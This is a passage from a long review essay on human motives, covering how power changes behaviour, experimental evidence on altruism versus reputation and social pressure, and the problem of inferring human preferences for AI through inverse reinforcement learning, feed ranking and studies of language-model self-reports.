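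Drazen and Ozbay argue that elected leaders may show more regard for others than appointed ones because they want to repay the people who chose them. A politician's good behaviour just after an election could therefore come from gratitude, and might fade as the gratitude does, even if the politician has developed no new taste for power.

### Feeling powerful

The psychologist Dacher Keltner has a theory about how power might change behaviour in the moment. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) describes his view that people without power hold back, pay attention to what others need and are alert to punishment. As they gain power, they respond more to rewards and act more freely. In this theory, power can both reveal existing motives and change them, because a person who stops holding back will act on wishes he already had, while one who responds more strongly to rewards may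 want things more than before. Power can also do good, since someone who enjoys helping people should help more when he feels free to act as he likes.

In one of Keltner's experiments, researchers randomly chose one member of each group of three to rate the others' work on a dull task, then brought the group five cookies. The raters were much more likely to take the last cookie, and they ate with their mouths open, scattering crumbs. They had not sought the role, so the experiment suggests that even trivial authority can worsen people's manners.

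In many other experiments, psychologists asked people to write about a time when they had power over someone, instead of giving them any. The psychologists assumed that this would make people feel powerful. This is a form of priming, in which a reminder or cue is supposed to influence later behaviour. In a 2003 experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, a fan blew annoyingly in participants' faces. About two-thirds of those who had written about having power moved the fan, compared with fewer than a third of those who had written about someone having power over them. Joris Lammers and colleagues reported in 2010 that people primed with power were more lenient about their own speeding or tax evasion than about other people's.

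If real power has this second effect, a person who gains it might not notice his own moral decline, because his standards for himself would slip along with his conduct. But Bendahan and colleagues point out that remembering power is different from having it. Participants may also guess what the researchers expect.

Attempts to repeat or extend this work have often failed. In *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019), recalling power did not improve online workers' mood as expected, and many such workers dislike the writing task. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, researchers published their plans in advance for three studies of whether people who feel powerful care less about their reputations. Overall, they found no evidence of this, and only a carefully modified version of the writing task made people feel more powerful.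 FORRT's database entry *From Power to Inaction* records one failed attempt to replicate a study of power and ambivalence.

Lammers et al. defend the method, having found that the effects of recalling power on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depended on how easily the memory came to mind. Replications could therefore fail because participants struggled to remember a time when they were powerful. This explanation is plausible, and the researchers tested it partly by manipulating how easy the task was. But psychologists have used this kind of explanation to save doubtful findings before. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) describes how several studies that did not reproduce a famous effect of priming people with ideas of old age were published as discoveries about when the effect occurs. Large independent studies later failed to find it.

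The problems with priming weaken the case for a general state of "feeling powerful" that makes people selfish, and Keltner's theory relies on such a state. These problems don't affect the experiments that gave people real control over money, or the comparisons of narrow winners and losers.

### Whether people saw it coming

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the reformer sincerely but wrongly expecting to rule well. None of the experiments or election studies above measured how people expected themselves to behave. Bendahan and colleagues came closest, but they asked what a responsible leader *should* do, and a student could have believed that a good leader would share the money while knowing that he himself would keep it.

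People may be poor at predicting how power would change their own motives. Someone who has never held power has no memory of how it feels, and people misjudge how even hunger will change what they want, though they have felt it thousands of times. Many people do expect power to corrupt. The followers Boehm studied watched for bossiness in their leaders, and constitutions limit how much any one official can do. But these precautions are mostly aimed at other people. Pronin's research on the bias blind spot suggests that a candidate could agree with Acton about politicians in general and still expect to be an exception.

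Researchers could test this with a small addition to the Swiss experiment. Before choosing the leaders, they could ask participants to predict how often they would pick each option with one follower and with three, and pay them for accuracy. If leaders who took the money had predicted that they would, they understood themselves and simply preferred the money. If they predicted their choices well with one follower but badly with three, the result would directly support Yudkowsky's claim that power brings out a desire people didn't know they had.

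## Kindness, approval and status

The leaders in the Swiss experiment decided anonymously how much to take from strangers, but most kindness has an audience, which makes its motive hard to identify. A man who carries an elderly neighbour's shopping upstairs may want to spare her the climb. He may also want her to think well of him, or want to stop feeling uncomfortable as he watches her struggle. Any of these motives would lead him to carry the bags. If asked, he would probably say that he did it for her, which might be true.

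### The hidden-motives view

The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people often have selfish motives which they hide even from themselves. They point out in their chapter on charity that people give more when others are watching, and that donors seldom check how much good their money does. This behavior makes more sense if donors want to look generous as well as to help. Hanson and Simler's explanation of why donors might not know this about themselves is much like Trivers's. Wei Dai's idea that altruism is a mask people drop when they are in power is similar.

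Hanson discusses the book with the philosopher Agnes Callard in Minds Almost Meeting's *Hidden Motives*. He explains that he and Simler were mainly interested in "distal" motives, meaning the genetic and cultural evolution that shaped a behaviour, rather than whatever plan a person has in mind. But he thinks knowing about distal motives can change how people act. For example, he believes that medicine does little for health and is mostly a way for people to show they care about each other, so when he is ill he worries less about whether he sees a doctor that day.

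Callard objects that learning why her sexual desires evolved would teach her nothing about them, because what she wants is so different from what the evolutionary story describes. Hanson replies that evolution explains many details of desire, such as which partners people find attractive. Both can be right, because a "distal motive" is an evolutionary explanation of her desires, not something she wants. Calling it a motive makes it easy to accuse people of hypocrisy when they are merely unaware of it.

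### When a benefit is not a motive

The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains why evolutionary theory does not support him. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an organism's own reproductive success and raises another's, so even a mindless creature can be altruistic in this sense. In psychology, altruism means wanting another's good for its own sake. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson point out that a parent may want nothing except her child's happiness, which makes her a psychological altruist even though her care also helps spread her genes.

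In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson suggests that unselfish concern for other people may come from parental care. If so, kindness to strangers could have benefited kind people in many ways during human evolution, without the kind person having any of those benefits in mind.

Another argument for universal selfishness rests on a similar mistake, though it doesn't involve evolution. The argument is that people who help others feel pleased, and so must have helped for the pleasure. But people are usually pleased to get what they want, whatever it is, as Batson and Shaw (1991) explain in *Evidence for Altruism*. A mother who wants her son to recover will be happy when he does. If she wanted only her own happiness, a doctor could satisfy her just as well with a convincing lie.

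A wish to help is harder to classify when someone acquired it through rewards. Suppose a boy's parents praise him whenever he shares his toys, and he eventually wants other children to have fun even when nobody will praise him. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz think that such a desire has a "taint" of egoism because of how he acquired it, but they still count it as a kind of altruism. Byrnes's approval reward, if it exists, might produce unselfish motives in this way. A craving for approval in childhood is therefore weak evidence that an adult helps people to be admired.

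### Leaving or helping

Batson's hypothesis is that sympathy for someone in need, which he calls empathy, makes people want that person's good as an end in itself. He and Shaw call such an end an "ultimate goal", by which they mean what a person wants, not why the desire evolved. They also accept that people can be mistaken about their own goals, so asking people what they want would not settle whether the hypothesis is true.

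Even a great sacrifice does not prove that a motive is selfless. As In-Mind's *Altruism* points out, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends may be acting to avoid the guilt he would feel if they died.

To find out which of two goals a person has, researchers need to make one available without the other. Batson and Shaw illustrate this better method with two imaginary colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to Frank, who has money. She may like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert. After lunch she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Her loss of interest in Frank once she can go without him suggests that she wanted the concert.

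Batson and his colleagues did this in 1981 with 44 female students. Each watched a recording of an actress pretending to receive electric shocks, believing it was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine. Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

Some students could go home if they refused, while others would have to watch Elaine through eight more trials. Each student also received a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that made her values and interests look either very like the student's own, which tends to increase sympathy, or very different. A student who only wanted to end her own discomfort could do so by leaving, but one who wanted Elaine's suffering to stop had to help. The table shows how many agreed to take the shocks.

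| What the student had read | Could go home | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine is very different from you | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine is very like you | 91% | 82% |

Most students who had little in common with Elaine left if they could, while most of those who resembled her helped whether or not they could leave. Each group had only 11 students, but Batson's team found the same pattern with other ways of making escape easy and with a different person in need.

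When the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even sympathetic students tended to leave if they could. Batson could reply that a sincere wish for someone's good may still be weaker than the wish to avoid pain.

### What else the students might have wanted

A sympathetic student might have expected to go on worrying about Elaine after leaving the room, and so had a selfish reason to help her. Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested this explanation by varying how easily participants thought they could put the person in need out of their minds. Batson's chapter *Premature Release of the Prime* reports that in both of Stocks's experiments, sympathetic people still helped when they expected to forget easily.

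The students might instead have worried about what others would think of them. In a 1986 experiment by Jim Fultz, Batson and others, participants read notes from a lonely first-year student, Janet, and then had an unexpected chance to befriend her. The researchers told some participants to imagine how Janet felt, which was meant to create sympathy, and told others to read her notes objectively. Some participants answered in a sealed envelope and knew that Janet would never hear of a refusal. For the rest, both Janet and the experimenter would find out. Sympathetic participants offered her more time than the others did in both conditions, so fear of disapproval couldn't explain the whole difference.

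This experiment was small, and a much larger replication only partly succeeded. Pooled results from many studies also suggest that telling people to imagine another person's feelings doesn't reliably make them more sympathetic than giving them no instructions. The evidence linking sympathy to helping seems stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2018 online study of 680 people that clearly supported this link.

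The most serious challenge came from *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, in which Cialdini, Brown and colleagues proposed that people help those they feel at one with, and so are partly helping themselves. Participants chose one of seven pairs of circles, which overlapped to different degrees, to show how they saw their relationship with another person. They also rated how far they would use the word "we" for the two of them. In three studies, sympathy no longer predicted helping once the researchers controlled for these answers. Maner, Luce and colleagues later got a similar result in *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping* when they controlled for oneness and bad moods.

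But a woman who chooses heavily overlapping circles for herself and her sister doesn't think she is her sister. If she saves money for her sister's old age, she is looking after her sister, not herself. She may choose those circles because she cares about her sister, in which case a researcher who controls for that choice also removes some of the caring. Batson repeated the research with what he considered better methods and found that sympathy did matter.

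Other explanations remain. Someone who believes God sees everything could still fear punishment after sealing the envelope. A person might also help because she wants to follow a rule that people should help, which is neither selfish nor quite a wish for the other's good. Batson admits there is no clear evidence either way about motives of this kind.

The behaviour of very young children makes both explanations less likely in at least some cases. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-old toddlers will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. Children that young probably don't manage their reputations, though their parents may have praised them for helping before.

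Batson's experiments make it hard to believe that people help only to relieve their own distress. But they don't establish that sympathetic people want only the other person's good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls his findings "not conclusive". The findings also concern people who already feel sympathy, while much ordinary giving happens because somebody asks.

### Paying to avoid the question

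Economists study giving with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money with a stranger who has no say. Many people give something away, which looks like concern for the stranger. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) had participants decide how to divide $10, then offered them $9 to leave instead. If they accepted, the stranger would get nothing but would never learn that there had been a game.

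About a third of participants took the $9 and left. Someone who cared only about money should have kept the whole $10, and someone who also cared about the stranger could have kept $9 and given away $1. Leaving makes sense for a person who doesn't want to give but doesn't want the stranger to know she kept everything. In a version where the stranger would never hear about the game even if the participant stayed, only one participant in 24 paid to leave.

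The people who left may have cared what the stranger thought of them, or they may have wanted to spare the stranger disappointment. The second motive is an odd kind of concern for another person, since it left the stranger with less money.

People also avoid finding out what their choices do to others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the equal division. Other participants saw only their own payoffs of $6 and $5. They could click a button, for free, to learn whether the $6 option was worse or better for the stranger, but many didn't. When the $6 option was in fact worse for the stranger, fewer than four in ten of this second group chose the equal division.

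Later researchers got similar results in a version where even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. People who avoid information under those conditions can't be protecting their reputations, so they may be protecting their own opinion of themselves.

Some people give even without an audience. In *Giving in Dictator Games*, Koch and Normann (2006) arranged for money to reach people who didn't know where it came from or that they were part of an experiment. They concluded that participants who still gave were moved mainly by something internal. That could be concern for the recipient or the wish to think of oneself as generous.

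In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier gave some people a chance to avoid being asked for a donation at home. Fundraisers for two charities visited thousands of homes near Chicago. Some households found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. This let people who enjoy giving arrange to be home, while those who dread being asked could go out.

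The flyer reduced the share of households that answered the door by 9 to 25 per cent. When it had a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28 to 42 per cent, mostly because fewer people made gifts of less than $10. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that refusing a fundraiser for a local charity felt as bad as losing $3.80.

Suppose a woman would get $2 worth of satisfaction from giving $5 to a fundraiser at her door. Giving leaves her $3 worse off, but refusing would feel like losing $3.80, so she gives. If she had known the fundraiser was coming, she could have stayed upstairs and avoided both losses. Her neighbour, who gets $8 of satisfaction from the same gift, would be glad to open the door. The two women look equally generous to the fundraiser because both give $5.

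The woman ticks the box because she expects that she would find it hard to say no. If the fundraiser had surprised her, she might have explained her $5 donation by saying that it was for a good cause. People may therefore predict the effect of social pressure quite well but still leave it out when they explain what they have done.

### Pictures of eyes

If people are very sensitive to being watched, even a picture of eyes might make them behave better. In 2006, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported that people in a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks when a picture of eyes hung above the price list as in weeks with a picture of flowers. Other researchers found that stylised eyes on a computer screen increased giving in the dictator game. The effect became a popular example of an unconscious concern for reputation.

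It has not held up well. Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the available experiments in 2017 and found no reliable effect of such pictures on generosity. A later review did find that they reduced antisocial behaviour such as littering, so the question isn't entirely closed. But these weak results only cast doubt on the idea that a picture alone can trigger the concern, since people do share more equally in front of a real audience and give because of a real fundraiser.

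### Underrating the neighbours

In a 2008 study, Jessica Nolan and colleagues, including Cialdini, asked 810 Californians why they saved energy at home. People rated the environment, benefits to society and saving money as more important than what their neighbours did. Yet their beliefs about how much their neighbours saved predicted their own efforts better than any of their other beliefs. That correlation could have arisen because people who save energy assume that everyone does, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

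Researchers hung messages on the doors of homes in California and then read the electricity meters. Some messages appealed to the environment, to social responsibility or to the household's budget, and one said that most of the neighbours were already saving energy. The message about the neighbours reduced consumption the most, but the residents who received it rated it the least motivating when interviewed.

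Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts this mistake. "My neighbours do it" doesn't sound like much of a reason for turning off the air conditioning, so people don't report it. Self-deception could also explain the mistake, since people don't like to look like conformists. Neither theory explains how the neighbours' example affected the residents' motives. They may have wanted to fit in, or they may have concluded that saving energy must be easier than they had thought.

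### Overrating self-interest

People can also overestimate how much self-interest affects others, as Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found in studies published in 1998. In one, students expected a $15 payment to make their peers far more willing to give blood. Most said they would give blood for nothing themselves, and the payment made only a modest difference to their answers. In another, people expected men and women to disagree more than they did about policies that mainly affect women.

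Chip Heath found something similar in the workplace when he had business students predict what motivated customer-service employees at a bank, in research published in 1999. The students expected pay and job security to matter more than the employees said they did, and learning new skills to matter less.

Some of these findings depend on people reporting their own motives accurately. An employee may say she values learning because it sounds better than valuing money, and it is easy to say you would give blood when you don't have to do it. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared predictions with behaviour at a charity flower sale in 2000. Beforehand, 83 per cent of students said they would buy a flower, and on average they expected 56 per cent of their peers to. Only 43 per cent did. The students were wrong mainly about themselves, and they overestimated their peers' generosity rather than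 being too cynical about it. But inflated self-reports can't so easily explain Miller and Ratner's result about men and women, because that study compared people's actual opinions on a policy with the opinions others expected them to hold.

Hanson observes that political scientists are more cynical about politics than ordinary people are, and he hopes that experts on other parts of life will come to accept cynical explanations too. The comparison suggests that people become more cynical as they learn more. Miller and Ratner's students, however, had not specially studied blood donors. They expected money to matter because "people look after themselves" is folk psychology, as familiar as "people are basically good". A less flattering explanation is not necessarily better informed, and a researcher who finds a selfish motive plausible may be relying on the same intuition as the students.

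This doesn't refute Hanson and Simler, who are more interested in reputation than in money. The Californian residents made both mistakes. They thought that saving money mattered more to them than their neighbours' example, but the message about the neighbours reduced electricity use more than the one about money. Someone who looked only for greed as a hidden motive would have missed the neighbours' influence.

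People sometimes even hide kindness behind a selfish excuse. In 2002, John Holmes, Miller and Melvin Lerner found that people gave more to a charity when they received a candle in return, but mainly when the need was serious. If they had only wanted candles, the seriousness of the need should have made no difference. The candle apparently let them help while telling themselves they were just buying something.

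## Learning human motives from behaviour and text

People often can't say what moves them, so engineers who want a machine to serve human wishes usually have it learn those wishes from examples. These might be records of what people do, such as which films they choose, or what they write about why they do things. Behaviour doesn't show why someone acted. Written explanations give reasons, but these can be mistaken, like those of the shoppers who explained why they preferred one of four identical pairs of stockings.

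### Working backwards from a walk home

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function and the machine learns to act in ways that score well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes somebody's actions and looks for a reward function that would make them sensible.

Suppose a man can walk home along the high street in 10 minutes or through the park in 15, and each minute of walking loses him 1 point. He takes the park. A machine that assumes he chooses well can infer that something about this route is worth at least 5 points to him, but not whether he enjoys the park or is avoiding something on the high street. It then observes that he takes the high street on Mondays, when the bakery there is closed. The park alone evidently isn't worth five extra minutes to him, so avoiding the bakery must be part of the reason he takes the park on other days.

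More observation solved that problem, but only because the machine assumed that the man always chooses the route he prefers. Real people are less consistent. Engineers usually allow for this with the formula that described the renters choosing between homes, in which *t* measures how reliably someone picks the option he values more. If the man takes the park on 80 per cent of the days when the bakery is open, the formula implies that *t* multiplied by the difference in value between the two routes is about 1.39. Several pairs of numbers give that result:

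| *t* | How much more he values the park route |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.39 |
| −1 | −1.39 |

The first two rows differ only in the units they use for value. The third describes a man who prefers the high street but tends to choose whatever he likes less, and it fits his walks exactly as well as the first two. A machine would reject the third description only if its programmers had assumed either that people tend to choose what they want or that this man dislikes spending extra minutes walking.

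### One set of actions, many possible motives

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. To make the task as easy as possible, they suppose that the machine is given the person's whole policy, meaning what the person does in every situation, but not the reward function or planner that produced it. The machine can then predict everything the person will do, and further observation would add no information.

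Even so, at least three very different accounts fit him perfectly:

| Account of the man | Reward for the route he takes | Reward for the other route | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine |

In each account, he walks through the park when the bakery is open and along the high street when it is closed. In fact, any reward function fits his behaviour if it is paired with a strange enough planner.

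The accounts make the same predictions, but a helpful machine would act differently under each. If the man is rational, it should leave him to his walk. If he is anti-rational, it should steer him past the bakery, and if he wants nothing, it doesn't matter what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that a machine with no assumptions about the planner has no safe option. Whatever it does for the man, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

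Plausible explanations of the man's route can conflict too, not only far-fetched ones such as that he hates every route he takes. He may avoid the bakery because he dislikes its smell, or because he likes cake so much that he doesn't trust himself to walk past. In the second case, a machine built to please him might bring him a cake, and he might not welcome it.

### Why the simplest account need not be the right one

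When several theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that preferring simpler accounts doesn't help to infer people's motives from their behaviour.

Suppose the shortest program for a reasonable account of the man, with his actual wants and weaknesses, has 10,000 lines. Adding a line or two that applies the planner to the reward function gives a program for his behaviour, and a few more lines turn that into the account in which he wants exactly what he does. That silly account therefore needs at most a handful more lines than the reasonable one, and so do the other two silly accounts. Two minus signs convert the reasonable account into its mirror image, in which he wants the opposite of everything he really wants and always fails to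 get it, so we can't use simplicity to tell those two apart either.

The reasonable account is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify which of the man's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include how strongly such numbers sway her for each product. An account in which she wants to do everything she does can leave this out, because in it she makes no mistakes.

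Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, because nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable account. Their result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right account of human motives is a single character long, but they would already have to know that account.

### Where the missing assumptions come from

People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions", and a machine would also need some to learn human motives.

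*Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, a follow-up post by one of the two researchers, suggests that these assumptions come from human evolution. People interpret one another with similar mental machinery, so they usually reach similar conclusions about a person's motives, and that person reaches much the same conclusion using the same machinery. It also leads people to see motives in the weather and the stock market. Humans and intelligent aliens would probably misread each other's motives, however much information they had about each other.

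If this is right, collecting more data won't let engineers avoid relying on human intuitions about motives. An engineer who hears about the man and the bakery may think of temptation at once, and feel that she has noticed it rather than assumed it. Instinct blindness would make such assumptions hard to list, let alone check. She also couldn't simply ask people which of their actions are mistakes, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people overlook their own biases and their answers can change with the order of the questions.

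A commenter on the post replied that a machine could learn about motives the way a new factory worker learns an unfamiliar word. The worker repeatedly hears a colleague say that a piece of equipment is "flooping", and gradually connects the word with a certain noise, a loose belt and a slipped gear. People could label examples of someone who "wants to take a walk" or "wants to be accepted", and the machine could find what the examples have in common. The concept would be vague at the edges, as most useful concepts are. The researcher objected that a goal is an interpretation people place on behaviour, not something that exists in the world like a doorknob.

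Labelled examples would probably be enough to rule out the anti-rational man, since people agree about him. But the labels carry the labellers' assumptions, so the method works well only where people's shared intuitions are right. If most people would say that a household saves energy to protect the environment, the machine will learn to produce that explanation even when the neighbours' example was the actual cause.

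### Allowing for mistakes

Programmers can instead build particular human errors into the machine's model of people. A model that includes how steeply people discount later benefits can account for the Amsterdam office workers who ordered fruit for the following week and then took chocolate on the day, whereas a model that assumes people are consistent cannot.

However, the machine still has to decide which snack to bring. It should bring fruit if the discount is a mistake, and chocolate if caring less about later is part of what the workers want. Psychologists can measure the discount, but their measurements don't show which of these is true.

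Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that a list of known errors is limited by current psychology, and that a machine will draw wrong conclusions if the list omits something important. A list may also include errors that people don't actually make. An engineer who compiled one in 2010 might have included the effects of seeing pictures of eyes, or of remembering a time when one had power, but later studies have cast doubt on both.

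Other researchers have proposed that the machine should learn people's errors along with their wants. One method starts by assuming that people are roughly rational, then adjusts to fit what they do. This assumption is mild and probably true. It would rule out a man who always does the opposite of what he wants, but it wouldn't show whether a man who avoids the bakery dislikes cake or likes it too much.

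The obvious way to find out is to ask him. He might say that he would buy a cake if he walked past. A machine can combine this answer with his behaviour, and researchers have extended the noisy-choice model to cover what people say as well as what they do. The machine must then assume that he is sincere and right about himself, which is safer for some questions than others. The renters could report how much they cared about a kitchen, but the shoppers didn't notice the effect of position. Combining evidence works best when the sources have different errors, because comparing them can then reveal the errors in each.

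### Doing without preferences as the target

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values. Tan and colleagues think most alignment researchers wrongly treat values as preferences. On the view they criticise, a person acts more or less to satisfy her preferences, a number can represent how strongly she prefers each outcome, and a well-aligned machine maximises that number for her. If the machine serves many people, it maximises some combination of their numbers.

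They object that people don't have a complete set of preferences in advance. People work out what they prefer from their reasons and values, often only when they have to choose, and the result depends on the context. There may be no fixed way to weigh some values against each other. A woman deciding between a job abroad and living near her ageing father may have no settled view of how much each matters to her until she makes up her mind, and perhaps not even then. Rational choice theory also can't be used to determine which preferences are acceptable, because it applies equally well to a kind person and a cruel one.

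This objection is stronger because motives change with circumstances. A machine built to satisfy a shopper's preferences has to choose between what she wants when hungry and what she wants after dinner, and her preferences don't determine which it should choose.

Tan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. People already hold one another to standards like these. A good pharmacist doesn't hand over whatever a customer asks for, and customers can say what a good pharmacist does even if they have never thought about their own preferences. Similarly, people might agree that a shopping assistant should offer to hold a hungry customer's large order until the customer has eaten.

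The proposal reduces the need to infer motives but doesn't remove it. The assistant still has to work out what a customer means and whether an unusual order is a mistake. The people who negotiate its standards will also rely on intuitions about what is good for customers, which may be wrong. But people can dispute a written standard, whereas an assumption inside a reward-learning program may go unnoticed for years.

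### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies infer what users want from their behaviour, and they do so on a very large scale. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes. This kind of ranking treats engagement as a revealed preference.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; final journal version 2025) compared these inferred wants with what users said. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants judged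 all the tweets, mixed together in random order, reporting how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| What participants judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
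| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm selected, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. But they wanted to see the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have got without any ranking. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made users spend more time on the site, so people can stay longer without getting more of what they say they want.

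Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person had said about them. The new selection was less angry and hostile than the algorithm's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Following people's stated wishes might therefore also have shown them less that they disagreed with.

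Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating tweets one by one is different from scrolling. Some may also have understated how much they like political quarrels because it isn't flattering. The study shows that people's clicks and statements differ on politics, but it doesn't show that the statements are always right.

A later study suggests why they disagree. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The posts in people's networks tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. When the algorithm chose among those posts, the values it favoured correlated slightly negatively with the users' own, at −0.15.

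People's own behaviour gave conflicting evidence of their values. The posts that Democrats reposted (0.41) and liked (0.25) matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07). For Republicans, the figures were 0.28 for reposts, 0.22 for likes and 0.06 for replies. A person may reply to a post because she thinks it is outrageous. Yet the company's published code suggests that the algorithm can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If it treats her objection as interest, it will show her more posts like the one she objected to.

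That explanation is still a hypothesis. The records of likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested directly. But the example shows a commercial product relying on the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Someone at the company had to decide how far a reply counts as evidence of what a person wants, and they couldn't work that out from the replies alone.

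### Why Macbeth likes low ceilings

A language model learns mainly by predicting human writing, which is full of people explaining why they did things, so it can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice. Its explanation of its own choice may reflect something about how it chose, or may just repeat what people usually say.

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. When a model recommends a spacious flat, its stated preference for space could be accurate simply because the recommendation and the explanation both reflect what people commonly write about flats. Nisbett and Wilson faced the same difficulty with people and solved it by comparing participants' explanations with those of observers who could only guess.

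In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models random preferences so that guessing would be useless. The team included Adam Morris, who had led the study of renters. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each one random weights from −100 to 100 for five features, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, without mentioning the weights in the training examples.

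The models learned to choose much as the characters would. The researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature, in separate conversations where the models couldn't look back at their earlier choices. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that fitted their actual choices.

| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
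| Before any training on the characters | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on their choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The untrained models did very poorly, which shows that common sense alone is almost no help with this task. The trained models did much better, although nobody had told them the weights. Practice at reporting some characters' weights also made them more accurate about the rest. It even helped with new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't chosen, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71. Common sense may explain part of the accuracy in that last test, since those preferences were not random.

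Plunkett and colleagues note that the best results resemble the 0.80 that people achieved when they chose homes. The comparison is loose, because the people had no training in reporting weights and chose for themselves, while the models answered as invented characters. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it, as a separate habit, to describe Macbeth correctly.

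Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined this possibility in models whose inner workings researchers can inspect. Partway through training, one large model's choices correlated 0.82 with the characters' true weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. After more training on choices alone, the correlation between its reports and its choices rose to 0.83. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose well but never to report accurately, so a system can act consistently on a preference that it can't describe.

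They then measured which newly trained components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. In models that reported accurately, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in models that didn't. This is some evidence that accurate reports and choices had a common source. However, the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so the test can't show whether a particular model is reporting on its own workings or has separately learned a correct description.

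### Looking inward or repeating what people say

Philosophers use the term privileged access for a person's ability to know her own mental state in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can recognise in herself without observing her own behaviour, while others have to infer it. A true statement about oneself doesn't require such access. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because its training included that description.

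Lindsey tested access more directly on Anthropic's Claude models. While a model was working, he added to it the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. It sometimes did, although the written prompt hadn't revealed the answer.

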